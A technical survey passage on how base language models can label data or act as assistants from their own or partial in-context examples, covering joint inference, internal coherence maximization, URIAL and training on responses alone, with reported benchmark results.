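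Yet similar examples do not always hurt performance. DAIL did better with similar examples than with random ones, even though Mistral-7B gets about four in ten MMLU questions wrong. Feng and colleagues also got better results when they grouped similar questions into batches. GPT-4o then identified duplicate questions with 87.3% accuracy, 2.0 points higher than when it received them one at a time. The likely difference is that similar MMLU questions may share a subject without leading to the same mistake, whereas the potato problems all contain the same trap.

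Several methods try to keep bad answers out of the prompt. The survey *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) describes MoT, which stores only high-confidence reasoning, and COSP, which chooses among the model's outputs by their consistency, diversity and repetition. Z-ICL instead tries to prevent copying by replacing the labels with synonyms and the most similar passage with text from near it. However, high confidence does not rule out a mistake that the model makes every time. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) keeps the diverse questions of Auto-CoT but has the model rewrite each solution using the others as examples, so that a solution no longer depends on a single attempt.

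## Can a model label a whole set of inputs by making its answers agree?

When a model generates its own demonstrations in one pass, it answers each example once, and its mistakes stay in the prompt. Alternatively, it can label the whole set of inputs jointly. It then searches for the answers that fit together best, and can revise any answer as the others change.

### Choosing all the answers at once

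When a model answers N inputs separately, it picks each answer yₙ to maximize p(yₙ | xₙ). Gadetsky and colleagues instead look for the whole list of answers that maximizes

p(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N) = p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) × … × p(y_N | x_N, x₁, y₁, …, x_N₋₁, y_N₋₁)

This method is called joint inference. Every factor after the first comes from an ordinary prompt with demonstrations, except that the method also has to choose the demonstrations' labels. With only one input, the formula is the same as answering that input on its own.

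In an example with invented probabilities, a model labels two film reviews. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the first review and 0.45 for the second, so if it labeled them separately, it would answer "positive" and "negative". But after seeing the first review with the label "positive", it gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the second. Two positive labels then have a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while "positive" followed by "negative" has only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so joint inference changes the second answer to "positive".

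The true answers don't depend on the order of the inputs, so the researchers average the score over random samples and orders. They can't try every set of answers, because 100 inputs with two possible labels allow about 10³⁰ sets, so they use two shortcuts. The first trains a small set of added weights until the model's separate answers score well together. The second is their repeated self-labeling procedure, in which the model answers each input repeatedly, with a random sample of the other inputs and their latest answers in the prompt. This procedure needs only prompts, so it works even when the weights are private. In each round, the model usually answers each input with five different samples, and the program keeps the most common answer. After five rounds, the inputs and their final answers serve as demonstrations for new inputs.

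The procedure resembles Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from a joint distribution that is too large to write down. Gibbs sampling redraws one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. In the experiments, the joint score and accuracy both rose over the rounds.

| Test | Model | Separate answers | Self-labeled examples | Gold examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
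| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 33.1% | 37.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.3% | 36.4% | 38.7% |

On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model revised its written reasoning along with its answers. Qwen gained 39 points on GSM8K, but Llama gained only about 10. Gold examples helped Qwen almost as much, falling short by 1.5 points, or about 20 of the 1,319 test problems. Qwen could evidently solve most of the problems already, and something about the bare prompt was lowering its score. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found that Qwen's mathematics scores depend heavily on the template. Much of the gain may therefore come from showing the model a usable layout, especially since the researchers removed badly formatted answers before using them as examples.

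On 10 of the 13 language tasks, self-labeled examples worked about as well as gold ones. They did much worse on SUBJ, where the model separates subjective sentences from objective ones (74.2% against 89.2%), and on TREC, where it sorts questions into six types (59.0% against 72.3%). The categories in these two datasets are perhaps less obvious from the inputs than the sentiment of a product review, where both kinds of examples gave 96.6%.

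A model can make its answers agree by giving every input the same one. After a long run of "positive", it gives another "positive" a high probability, so the set scores well even if half of it is wrong. The version that trains weights counters this by rewarding variety, measured as the entropy of the average answer. In the prompting version, the researchers put equal numbers of each label in the sample. They had also balanced the datasets, so equal numbers matched the true proportions. That would not be the case for a set of messages of which 1% are fraudulent.

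The method also needs a model that can learn from demonstrations. On movie reviews, Llama 3.2 1B scored 68.6% with no examples, 61.0% with gold-labeled examples and 54.3% with examples it had labeled itself. When gold-labeled examples helped a small model, its self-labeled examples usually did too.

### Internal coherence maximization

In the joint formula, each answer depends only on the ones before it. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, makes each label depend on all the others. It gives a set of labels the score

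α × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other inputs and their labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is the mutual predictability. It is high when a base model can confidently predict each label from all the others. The constant α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to logical consistency, for which the researchers wrote simple rules. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be true, nor can both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". These rules make it harder for the program to give everything the same label.

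The program can't check every possible set of labels, so it searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few inputs, typically eight.
2. It picks another input, preferring those with a logical link to inputs it has already labeled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in view of the current set. It can also return to an input and relabel it.
3. If the new label causes a contradiction, the program compares the consistent ways to resolve it and picks the one with the highest score.
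4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it accepts with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls.

Suppose the program begins with "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both labeled true by chance. It adds "5 + 5 = 10" and labels it true, which contradicts the first label. Labeling either claim false would remove the contradiction, but the labels are far more predictable to the model when "5 + 5 = 8" is the false one. The program can therefore correct an early mistake later. Accepting some worse sets of labels also helps the search leave a poor starting point. A drop of 5 in score has a 61% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 10, but only a 0.7% chance at a temperature of 1.

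Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. In their version of GSM8K, the model judges whether a given solution is correct instead of solving the problem, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. TruthfulQA has true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Alpaca has pairs of responses to a user's request, and the model picks the more helpful and harmless one. The table below shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 base models after training on different labels.

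| Task | ICM labels | Labels from the dataset | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judging solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The dataset labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA are gold labels, but those for Alpaca come from one person per pair, while the test uses the majority view of four people. ICM may lead on Alpaca partly because a model predicts a group's view better than a single annotator does. ICM also reached about 80% at identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, roughly the same as gold labels, while human annotators got 60%.

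The inputs in these tasks already contain answers. An Alpaca input, for instance, is a request with two complete responses, and the missing label is a single word. ICM's success is therefore evidence about inputs without labels, but it is little evidence of what a request alone would contribute.

The contradiction rules also can't determine which of two opposite labelings is correct, which is the missing-sign problem from the two-cluster theory. Wen and colleagues give the example of four claims, which are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels false, true, false, true satisfy the rules, but so do true, false, true, false. Only what the model has already learned about harmlessness favors the first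 set. When the researchers invented a preference that no model could have learned already, for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

### An assistant trained on the model's own labels

Accounts of the assistant trained with ICM differ because *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has two versions. In the first, ICM labeled about 6,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model, which scores responses, was trained on these labels and then labeled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs. The final reward model was right on 75.0% of RewardBench, a test of such models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. Reinforcement learning with the two reward models turned the base model of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into two assistants, and the one trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons.

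The later version of the paper uses Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs. The two assistants did equally well on average. The unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the high quality of the human labels for tasks with clear answers. The reward model trained on human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM labels, the reverse of the earlier version's result.

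People still contributed a good deal to both assistants. They wrote the criterion, and existing data supplied the responses to compare. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, says that ICM still needs human input such as a task description. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the inputs were so long that the labeled examples wouldn't fit in a prompt, so the researchers instead measured predictability by training on most of the labels and predicting the rest. The assistants show that a base model can recognize helpful responses well enough to train on its own judgments, but their behavior comes from changed weights, so they aren't examples of in-context steering.

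### Which parts of the method matter?

ICM combines several ingredients, and some of them are much simpler than the whole. On 23 January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published tests of the separate parts in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They used the same datasets and Llama 3.1 base models as the original study, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the rest. For each method, they calculated how much of the possible improvement it recovered:

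(accuracy with the method − accuracy with no examples) / (accuracy with gold labels − accuracy with no examples)

Examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between an empty prompt and a prompt with many gold examples. Repeated self-labeling, with contradictions removed after every round, recovered 83–100%. When the researchers trained the models on the labels instead, the figures were 62–96% for random labels and 91–99% for repeated self-labeling. None of these simple methods directly searches for mutually predictable labels, but labels that a model predicts from one another tend to become predictable anyway.

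The two ends of these ranges come from very different tasks. On Alpaca, one example with a random label scored within a point of gold examples. A random label is wrong half the time, so it can't teach the model which responses people prefer. The example can only show what the task looks like, and the model chooses between responses using the preferences it already has. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points and then leveled off at about 61%, while gold labels reached about 68% with 16 examples, so the gold labels carried information that the layout did not. On the blog posts, random labels did worse than no examples at all. Min and colleagues' finding about random labels thus holds in a much newer model, but how far it holds depends on the task.

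Repeated self-labeling closed much of the remaining gap. The researchers took answers the model gave without examples, put eight of them in each prompt to label more inputs, and then used 128 of the new answers as examples for the test. GSM8K results didn't improve much until at least the second round. More rounds or more examples added at most a point or two, and starting from random labels made little difference. Choosing the most confident answers helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but hardly mattered after that.

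The TruthfulQA scores need more caution than the others because some information from the gold labels leaks into a method that is supposed to use none. In both studies, the consistency rule for this dataset groups answers by their gold labels. For example, the false answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule requires all of these to have the same label, so if the model labels one as false, the others must be false too.

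Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and the settings its developers confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy reached 65%, then slowly fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would require gold labels to find it. ICM is also slow. Checking one new label means recalculating the probability of every label in the set, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while repeated self-labeling handled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

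A small flaw in the original prompts may also have affected the scores. The prompts ended with a space, which Llama's tokenizer rarely produces before a word, so the model was more likely to continue with a number. Removing the space improved the results slightly for prompts with no examples and more for prompts with random labels. Differences of a few points between the two studies therefore mean little.

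When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on gold labels gained roughly 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. The researchers think that large training runs teach a model something new, which its own labels can't do. They didn't test ICM at this size.

### Is agreement worth more than accuracy?

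If simple methods do nearly as well as ICM, it isn't clear that agreement among the labels matters in itself. The best evidence that it does comes from *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), which used ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups. The base model labeled survey questions as, say, a typical Turkish respondent would answer them. A chat model was then given the labeled questions as examples and predicted the group's answers to other questions. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy was 71.7% on a survey of national opinions and 81.9% on a survey of American political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% with gold labels.

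The researchers then changed some of ICM's labels at random, keeping the share of correct ones the same while making the set less coherent. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys, and on the national one it dropped to the level of a prompt with no examples. Wen and colleagues had seen a similar loss with random errors on their own tasks. Two equally accurate sets of labels can differ in usefulness because their mistakes differ in kind. ICM's mistakes are plausible to the model, whereas random ones conflict with the rest of the set and may make the whole prompt look unreliable. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the benefit of agreement from the harm of obvious noise.

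Mahbub and colleagues also tested open-ended writing. ICM selected existing answers that seemed to represent a political group, and the chat model used them as examples when it wrote new ones. A judge model rated how well the new answers represented the group, giving 4.29 out of 5 with ICM's choices and 4.44 with gold ones. The candidate answers came from other language models, so the prompts contained complete responses that the chat model had not written.

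Accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. On three of the four datasets, the small model OLMo-3-7B did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples. A base model can supply only opinions it has learned to associate with a group.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this dependence. It defines coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, which is essentially what joint inference maximizes. Repeated self-labeling approximates this objective, and ICM optimizes a related one in which predictions run in both directions. The model can also describe a coherent set of answers briefly, because more probable outcomes take fewer bits to specify (one bit for a probability of 1/2, three for 1/8). Preferring short descriptions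 leads to accurate answers when the model's expectations are close to the truth. In this theory, pretraining supplies the missing supervision, so the theory also predicts failure when pretraining favors a wrong pattern.

### Labels that agree and are all wrong

Three invented multiplication problems show how this can happen. Each has two proposed answers and a note in the prompt that a professor gave one of them. The professor's answer is always wrong.

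| Claim | Professor's answer | Correct label | Label that follows the professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 408 | 418 | True | False |
| 17 × 24 = 418 | 418 | False | True |
| 13 × 19 = 247 | 237 | True | False |
| 13 × 19 = 237 | 237 | False | True |
| 23 × 16 = 368 | 358 | True | False |
| 23 × 16 = 358 | 358 | False | True |

Both sets of labels obey the rule that two different answers can't both be true, so the choice between them depends on mutual predictability. Suppose the model is a little uncertain about the arithmetic. When the other five labels are correct, it gives the correct sixth label a probability of 0.8. When the other five follow the professor, the pattern is easier to detect, and it gives the matching sixth label a probability of 0.9. The correct set scores 6 × log 0.8 = −1.34, and the professor's set scores 6 × log 0.9 = −0.63. The professor's set therefore scores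 higher under ICM's rule, even though every label in it is wrong.

Repeated self-labeling could reach the same result gradually. If the model's first answers follow the professor slightly more often than the arithmetic, most examples in the next round will show the professor being right, which makes the model follow the professor even more often. Neither method uses external evidence that would reveal the mistake.

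The January tests did not include such situations. Shrivastava and colleagues noted that their datasets had roughly equal numbers of each label, no feature more noticeable than the truth, and a definite answer to every question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a February 2026 follow-up by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, studies harder cases. It tests repeated self-labeling and several methods that read a model's internal activity, but not ICM.

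One of its datasets uses the same kind of professor. Each GSM8K problem comes with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt says that a professor gave the answer from one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually lowered scores by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that a professor's opinion stands out more to the model than punctuation does.

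Even when the prompt stated the task clearly, the labels often tracked a different feature. On political statements, the prompt asked whether each was factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method, including repeated self-labeling, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from a news site, most methods labeled by toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content. Repeated self-labeling was the exception there, so it doesn't always pick the most noticeable feature.

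Unequal numbers of each label also hurt performance. The researchers asked models to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, given a set of unlabeled examples of which 99% or all were safe. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 50%. No method that relied on the unlabeled examples exceeded 75%. A method trained on labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with the larger Llama model.

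Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would produce confident labels for the mathematics and uncertain ones for the politics, but repeated self-labeling produced confident labels for both. In a March 2026 summary of the study, Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, which made the labels agree with one another but followed a rule nobody had asked for.

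A few human labels could break such a pattern if they were on the right questions. Mahbub and colleagues found that human labels helped more on the questions where ICM was least certain than on arbitrary ones. Choosing questions this way works when the model lacks knowledge about a group. It would be less useful against the professor's answers, because the model would be most certain about the labels that a person needed to correct.

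## Which half of an instruction-response example makes a base model act as an assistant?

Most of the experiments so far asked a model for a label or a final answer, whereas an assistant has to write a whole reply. Complete examples in the prompt can get a base model to do this fairly well, so an experimenter can delete either the instruction or the response from each example and see how much of the effect remains.

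Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gave the base model Llama-2-13B 300 requests for creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended answers. For each request, a program searched about 9,700 older requests with ChatGPT responses and added the most similar request-response pairs to the prompt, an average of 9.4. GPT-4 then compared the replies with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them.

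The examples didn't need to resemble the new request to help. With randomly chosen examples, the model still won 62.9% of the time, keeping about three quarters of the improvement. Random examples can hardly supply facts for the new reply, so they must mostly show the model what kind of text to write.

Lin and colleagues went further with URIAL, a prompt that uses the same few examples for every request. They built JustEval to test it. By default, URIAL has three examples and a system prompt that describes in general terms how a helpful and safe assistant behaves. In the examples, users ask about renewable energy, how a detective can lawfully get a confession, and how to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues wrote the responses in the style of a chatbot, with a warm opening, a numbered list where it fits, and a friendly summary. In the response about the friend, the assistant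 consoles the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

On Llama-2-7B, the average of the six JustEval scores was 2.90 with only a template and 3.18 with ordinary examples in a plain style. It rose to 3.72 with retrieved examples and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of the tuned chat version. On Mistral-7B, URIAL beat the official tuned model, 4.63 to 4.44. Comparing plain examples with URIAL doesn't isolate the effect of style, because URIAL also has the system prompt and different questions. The average reply also grew from 87 to 200 words, which may have raised the judge model's scores.

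Lin and colleagues also looked at why so little material is enough. They took replies by tuned models and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of a reply. Still, a few tokens can change a reply a great deal, since one that begins with "sorry" will continue very differently from one that begins with "Here are".

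### Where examples fall short of tuning

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with answers scored out of 10.

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned version, first turn | Tuned version, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
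| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL did about as well as tuning only on Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, two of the models in the original study, and only in the first turn. The gap is wider on newer models, probably more because tuning has improved than because the prompt works less well. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score with URIAL hardly changed, while the tuned version's score rose by 1.6 points.

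The second turns are poor partly because URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. Adding a follow-up question and answer to each of the three examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's by only about a tenth of a point.

Adding more single exchanges to the prompt improved first-turn scores up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, and then scores leveled off. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-8B won 3.0% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo with no examples, 8.7% with one, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. Training on the same kind of examples kept improving scores for longer, but it took at least 2,000 of them to match the best first-turn score that Llama-3.1-8B reached with 20 to 30 in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a response style from its prompt but gets too weak a signal to benefit from many examples.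 That would explain the early plateau, since fewer than fifty examples are enough to show a style.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL, and the best one raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. Adding two more examples raised it only to 7.81. Searching with the MT-Bench questions inflated these scores, but the fourth example also raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 7.3% to 8.6%.

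Some of URIAL's apparent success comes from its decoding settings. Its code always picks the most probable token and applies a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Sampling tokens randomly hurt the base model most when it had no examples, while the tuned version did about equally well under every setting.

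The examples have more than a negligible effect. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the same base model won 2.9% of comparisons without examples and 8.2% with URIAL. Mediocre replies seem to get generous absolute grades on MT-Bench even when they would lose a direct comparison.

### Format, system prompt and examples

URIAL combines a system prompt, examples, and a format, which is the set of headings and symbols that separate a user's request from the reply. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the three parts separately on base Llama-2 models. GPT-4o scored the replies to 200 JustEval instructions, half of them about safety. The table shows the average of the six scores.

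| Included with the request | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Format | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Examples | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

The examples mattered most. The 7B model with examples alone beat the 70B model with everything except examples. With the examples included, the format and system prompt barely changed the average, although the system prompt made the two smaller models safer and slightly less helpful.

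Huang and colleagues also kept URIAL's questions and replaced its responses with GPT-4's. This lowered the scores of the 7B and 13B models and raised nearly all of the 70B model's scores. Changing only the responses was therefore enough to change the scores.

Their results were weaker on IF-Eval, which tests requirements that a program can check. Llama-2-7B met an average of 26.5% of them as a base model, 20.6% with URIAL and 41.5% in its tuned chat version. For the 70B model, the figures were 30.9%, 31.1% and 45.5%. URIAL made these models sound much more like assistants but did not make them better overall at following exact requirements.

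### Keeping only the responses

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, deleted the instructions from URIAL's examples. The resulting prompt, URIAL-R, begins with a system prompt explaining that users write under one heading and the assistant replies under another. Four responses follow, each under the reply heading, with no requests between them. The prompt ends with the new request under the user heading, then an empty reply heading for the model to continue from.

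An and colleagues ran this prompt on the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with all 1,000 JustEval instructions. Its scores on all six measures were similar to full URIAL's and well above those of a template with no examples. They published the scores as charts without exact figures, so complete pairs could still have a small advantage.

Versions of URIAL differ between studies, which makes small differences in score hard to compare. The original study's default version has three examples, including a refusal of a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues' version also has three, about renewable energy, a school mathematics problem and deep-frying a turkey, but none is a refusal. An and colleagues count four examples in their version, including a refusal, while Huang and colleagues cite the same version but count three.

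Part of URIAL-R's advantage over the bare template probably also comes from its system prompt, which the template lacks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adding the system prompt to the format alone closed 41–45% of the gap to the full prompt, and it raised the 70B model's safety score from 1.74 to 4.43. A fairer baseline for URIAL-R would include the system prompt and no responses. The comparison with full URIAL doesn't have this problem, because both use the same system prompt.

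Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison with exact scores. They used URIAL's three examples, then added three more that their search had found. The table shows first-turn scores on MT-Bench.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Responses only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
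| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |
| Each response moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random responses from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random responses from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |

With three examples, the responses alone gave 89% of the gain from correct pairs for Mistral and 83% for Llama, while the questions alone lowered both scores. This is the clearest evidence that most of the gain from a short prompt comes from the responses. However, the differences are small and were measured on 80 questions.

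With six examples, the responses alone gave only about half of the gain. Pairing may become more useful as examples accumulate, because the model then has more examples of how a response fits its request. The selection could also explain this result, because the search picked the last three examples for how well they worked as complete pairs, so they were likely to work less well without their questions.

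Mismatched instruction-response pairs usually worked worse than no examples, and sometimes much worse. In classification, by contrast, random labels often preserved most of the benefit of examples. Deleting the instructions also removes the correct pairing, but it leaves no visible mistake for the model to copy.

The responses also reveal some of what the missing requests asked. In Zhao and colleagues' version of URIAL, one response begins by offering help with a question about deep-frying a turkey, and Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's responses to restate the question at the start. A prompt containing only the responses therefore still indirectly shows the model that replies address what someone asked.

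### Training on responses alone

Training experiments are a stronger test because they can use thousands of responses and control for such traces. An and colleagues trained four base models on the responses from three instruction datasets. Each training text consisted of a marker for the assistant's turn and a response. The models were then tested with a user's request before the marker, an arrangement absent from the training texts.

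Three students judged replies to 805 requests and accepted only 5% of the replies from the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the results after training with those from ordinary instruction tuning on the same data.

| Source of the training data | Size | Accepted after training on responses | Accepted after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, responses by GPT-4 | 52,000 | 97% | 99% |
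| Dolly, responses by people | 15,000 | 87% | 96% |
| LIMA, curated responses | 1,000 | 87% | 93% |

A response-trained model's replies can be acceptable but still worse than those of a pair-trained model. In direct comparisons scored by GPT-4 and adjusted for length, the response-trained Gemma-2-9B won 40.0% of the time against its pair-trained counterpart, averaged over the datasets, and the response-trained Gemma-2-2B won 37.6%.

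Hewitt, Liu and colleagues independently found much the same in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). They trained two base models on LIMA's responses alone. Llama-2-7B trained this way won 43.3% of comparisons with the version trained on instruction-response pairs, and OLMo-7B won 43.7%. Without either kind of training, the two models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

Two of their controls rule out simpler explanations. The words "user" and "assistant" in the turn markers might already suggest a helpful conversation, so they replaced them with the letters A and B. Llama-2-7B's win rate dropped only from 43.3% to 41.8%. They also had GPT-4 find the responses that began by rephrasing the instruction, 99 out of 1,030, and rewrite them without that opening. With these changes, OLMo-7B still had a win rate of 43.3%.

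How can a model learn to answer a request from training that contains no requests? Hewitt and colleagues propose that a base model already knows which response belongs to which instruction but finds some other continuation more likely than either a right or a wrong response. They tested this by comparing the probability of an instruction's own response with that of a response to another instruction:

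p(own response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

This held in 80.4% of cases for the base Llama-2-7B and in 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, so tuning on pairs did not improve the match in either model.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that after a question about candle wax, a base model gives a 99% probability to another question, 0.9% to a reply about wax and 0.1% to a reply about bread. Training on responses then makes every reply-like text 1,000 times as likely relative to everything else. The weights become 99, 900 and 100, so the reply about wax now has a probability of about 82%. The training examples contained nothing about wax, and the preference for the right reply came entirely from the base model.

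A base model can learn to answer instructions even from training text that contains no responses. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational style. The average of the model's five ordinary JustEval scores rose from 2.12 to 3.24, compared with 3.70 after training on LIMA's responses. The rewriting gave the passages an assistant's tone, so this isn't a test of raw news text.

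### Poems, chess games and three rules

If only the kind of response shown in training mattered, training on the wrong kind should fail. Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on pairs from a single narrow task, then gave them ordinary requests. The table shows their win rates against the same base models trained on LIMA's pairs instead.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
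| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poems, but the results list that figure for mathematics. Either way, a model trained only on 571 poems answered general questions far better than the base model, and it answered them in prose.

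The models still showed traces of their training. The recipe-trained model started an answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, as if listing ingredients. Mathematics-trained models tended to end their answers with the symbols that mark a final result in that dataset, and they kept to the mathematical style on requests that closely resembled the training problems. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games start in one of a few ways.

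These examples were complete pairs, so they could have taught the model that a reply should follow a request. To find out how little is needed, Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and applied them to the base Llama-2-7B without any training:

p(w | text) = p_base(w | text) × p_rules(w | text) / Z

Here w is the next token, and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rules give each token a score s, which multiplies its probability by eˢ before the rescaling.

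1. The token that ends the text gets a score of 15n/250 after n tokens. At 100 tokens this is 6, so ending becomes about 400 times as likely.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. "Should" gets −6 and "I" gets −5, while a line break and an exclamation mark get +1.
3. Every token that has already appeared in the reply gets −1.5, which cuts its probability to about a fifth.

With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. Leaving out the first rule lowered this to 10.4%, leaving out the second to 16.3%, and leaving out the third to 14.3%.

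In a blog post with the same title, Hewitt explains where the rules came from. Base models rarely end a text soon enough, they tend to repeat the formatting of the prompt, and they often write a reasonable first sentence followed by variations on it. LLaMA-13B's repetitive list about bond purchases shows the last problem. The third rule also resembles the repetition penalty in URIAL's decoding settings, which may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' base models did so well without examples.

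None of the rules refers to instructions or shows the model a response. They only block some of the continuations that interfere with answering. The replies aren't very good, though. When asked how US states got their names, the rule-adjusted model described the country's size and population. Its win rates were in the low twenties, only about half of what training on varied responses achieved, so showing a model suitable responses still helps a lot.

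### What the instructions still contribute

Training on instruction-response pairs consistently produced better assistants than training on responses alone, most clearly when a request contained several requirements. InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into separate requirements and counts how many a reply meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of them untuned, 69% after training on Alpaca's responses and 77% after training on the pairs. Gemma-2-9B met 28%, 74% and 79%. Responses alone therefore brought 80–90% of the improvement, but the rest is noticeable in practice.

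One request was for five questions about thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The pair-trained Llama followed this format. The response-trained one wrote good questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Pair-trained models were also better at choosing a layout. When someone asked for common topics in job interviews, the pair-trained model wrote a numbered list and the response-trained one wrote a paragraph. The automatic judge preferred the list, though this may partly reflect the usual bias toward such formatting.

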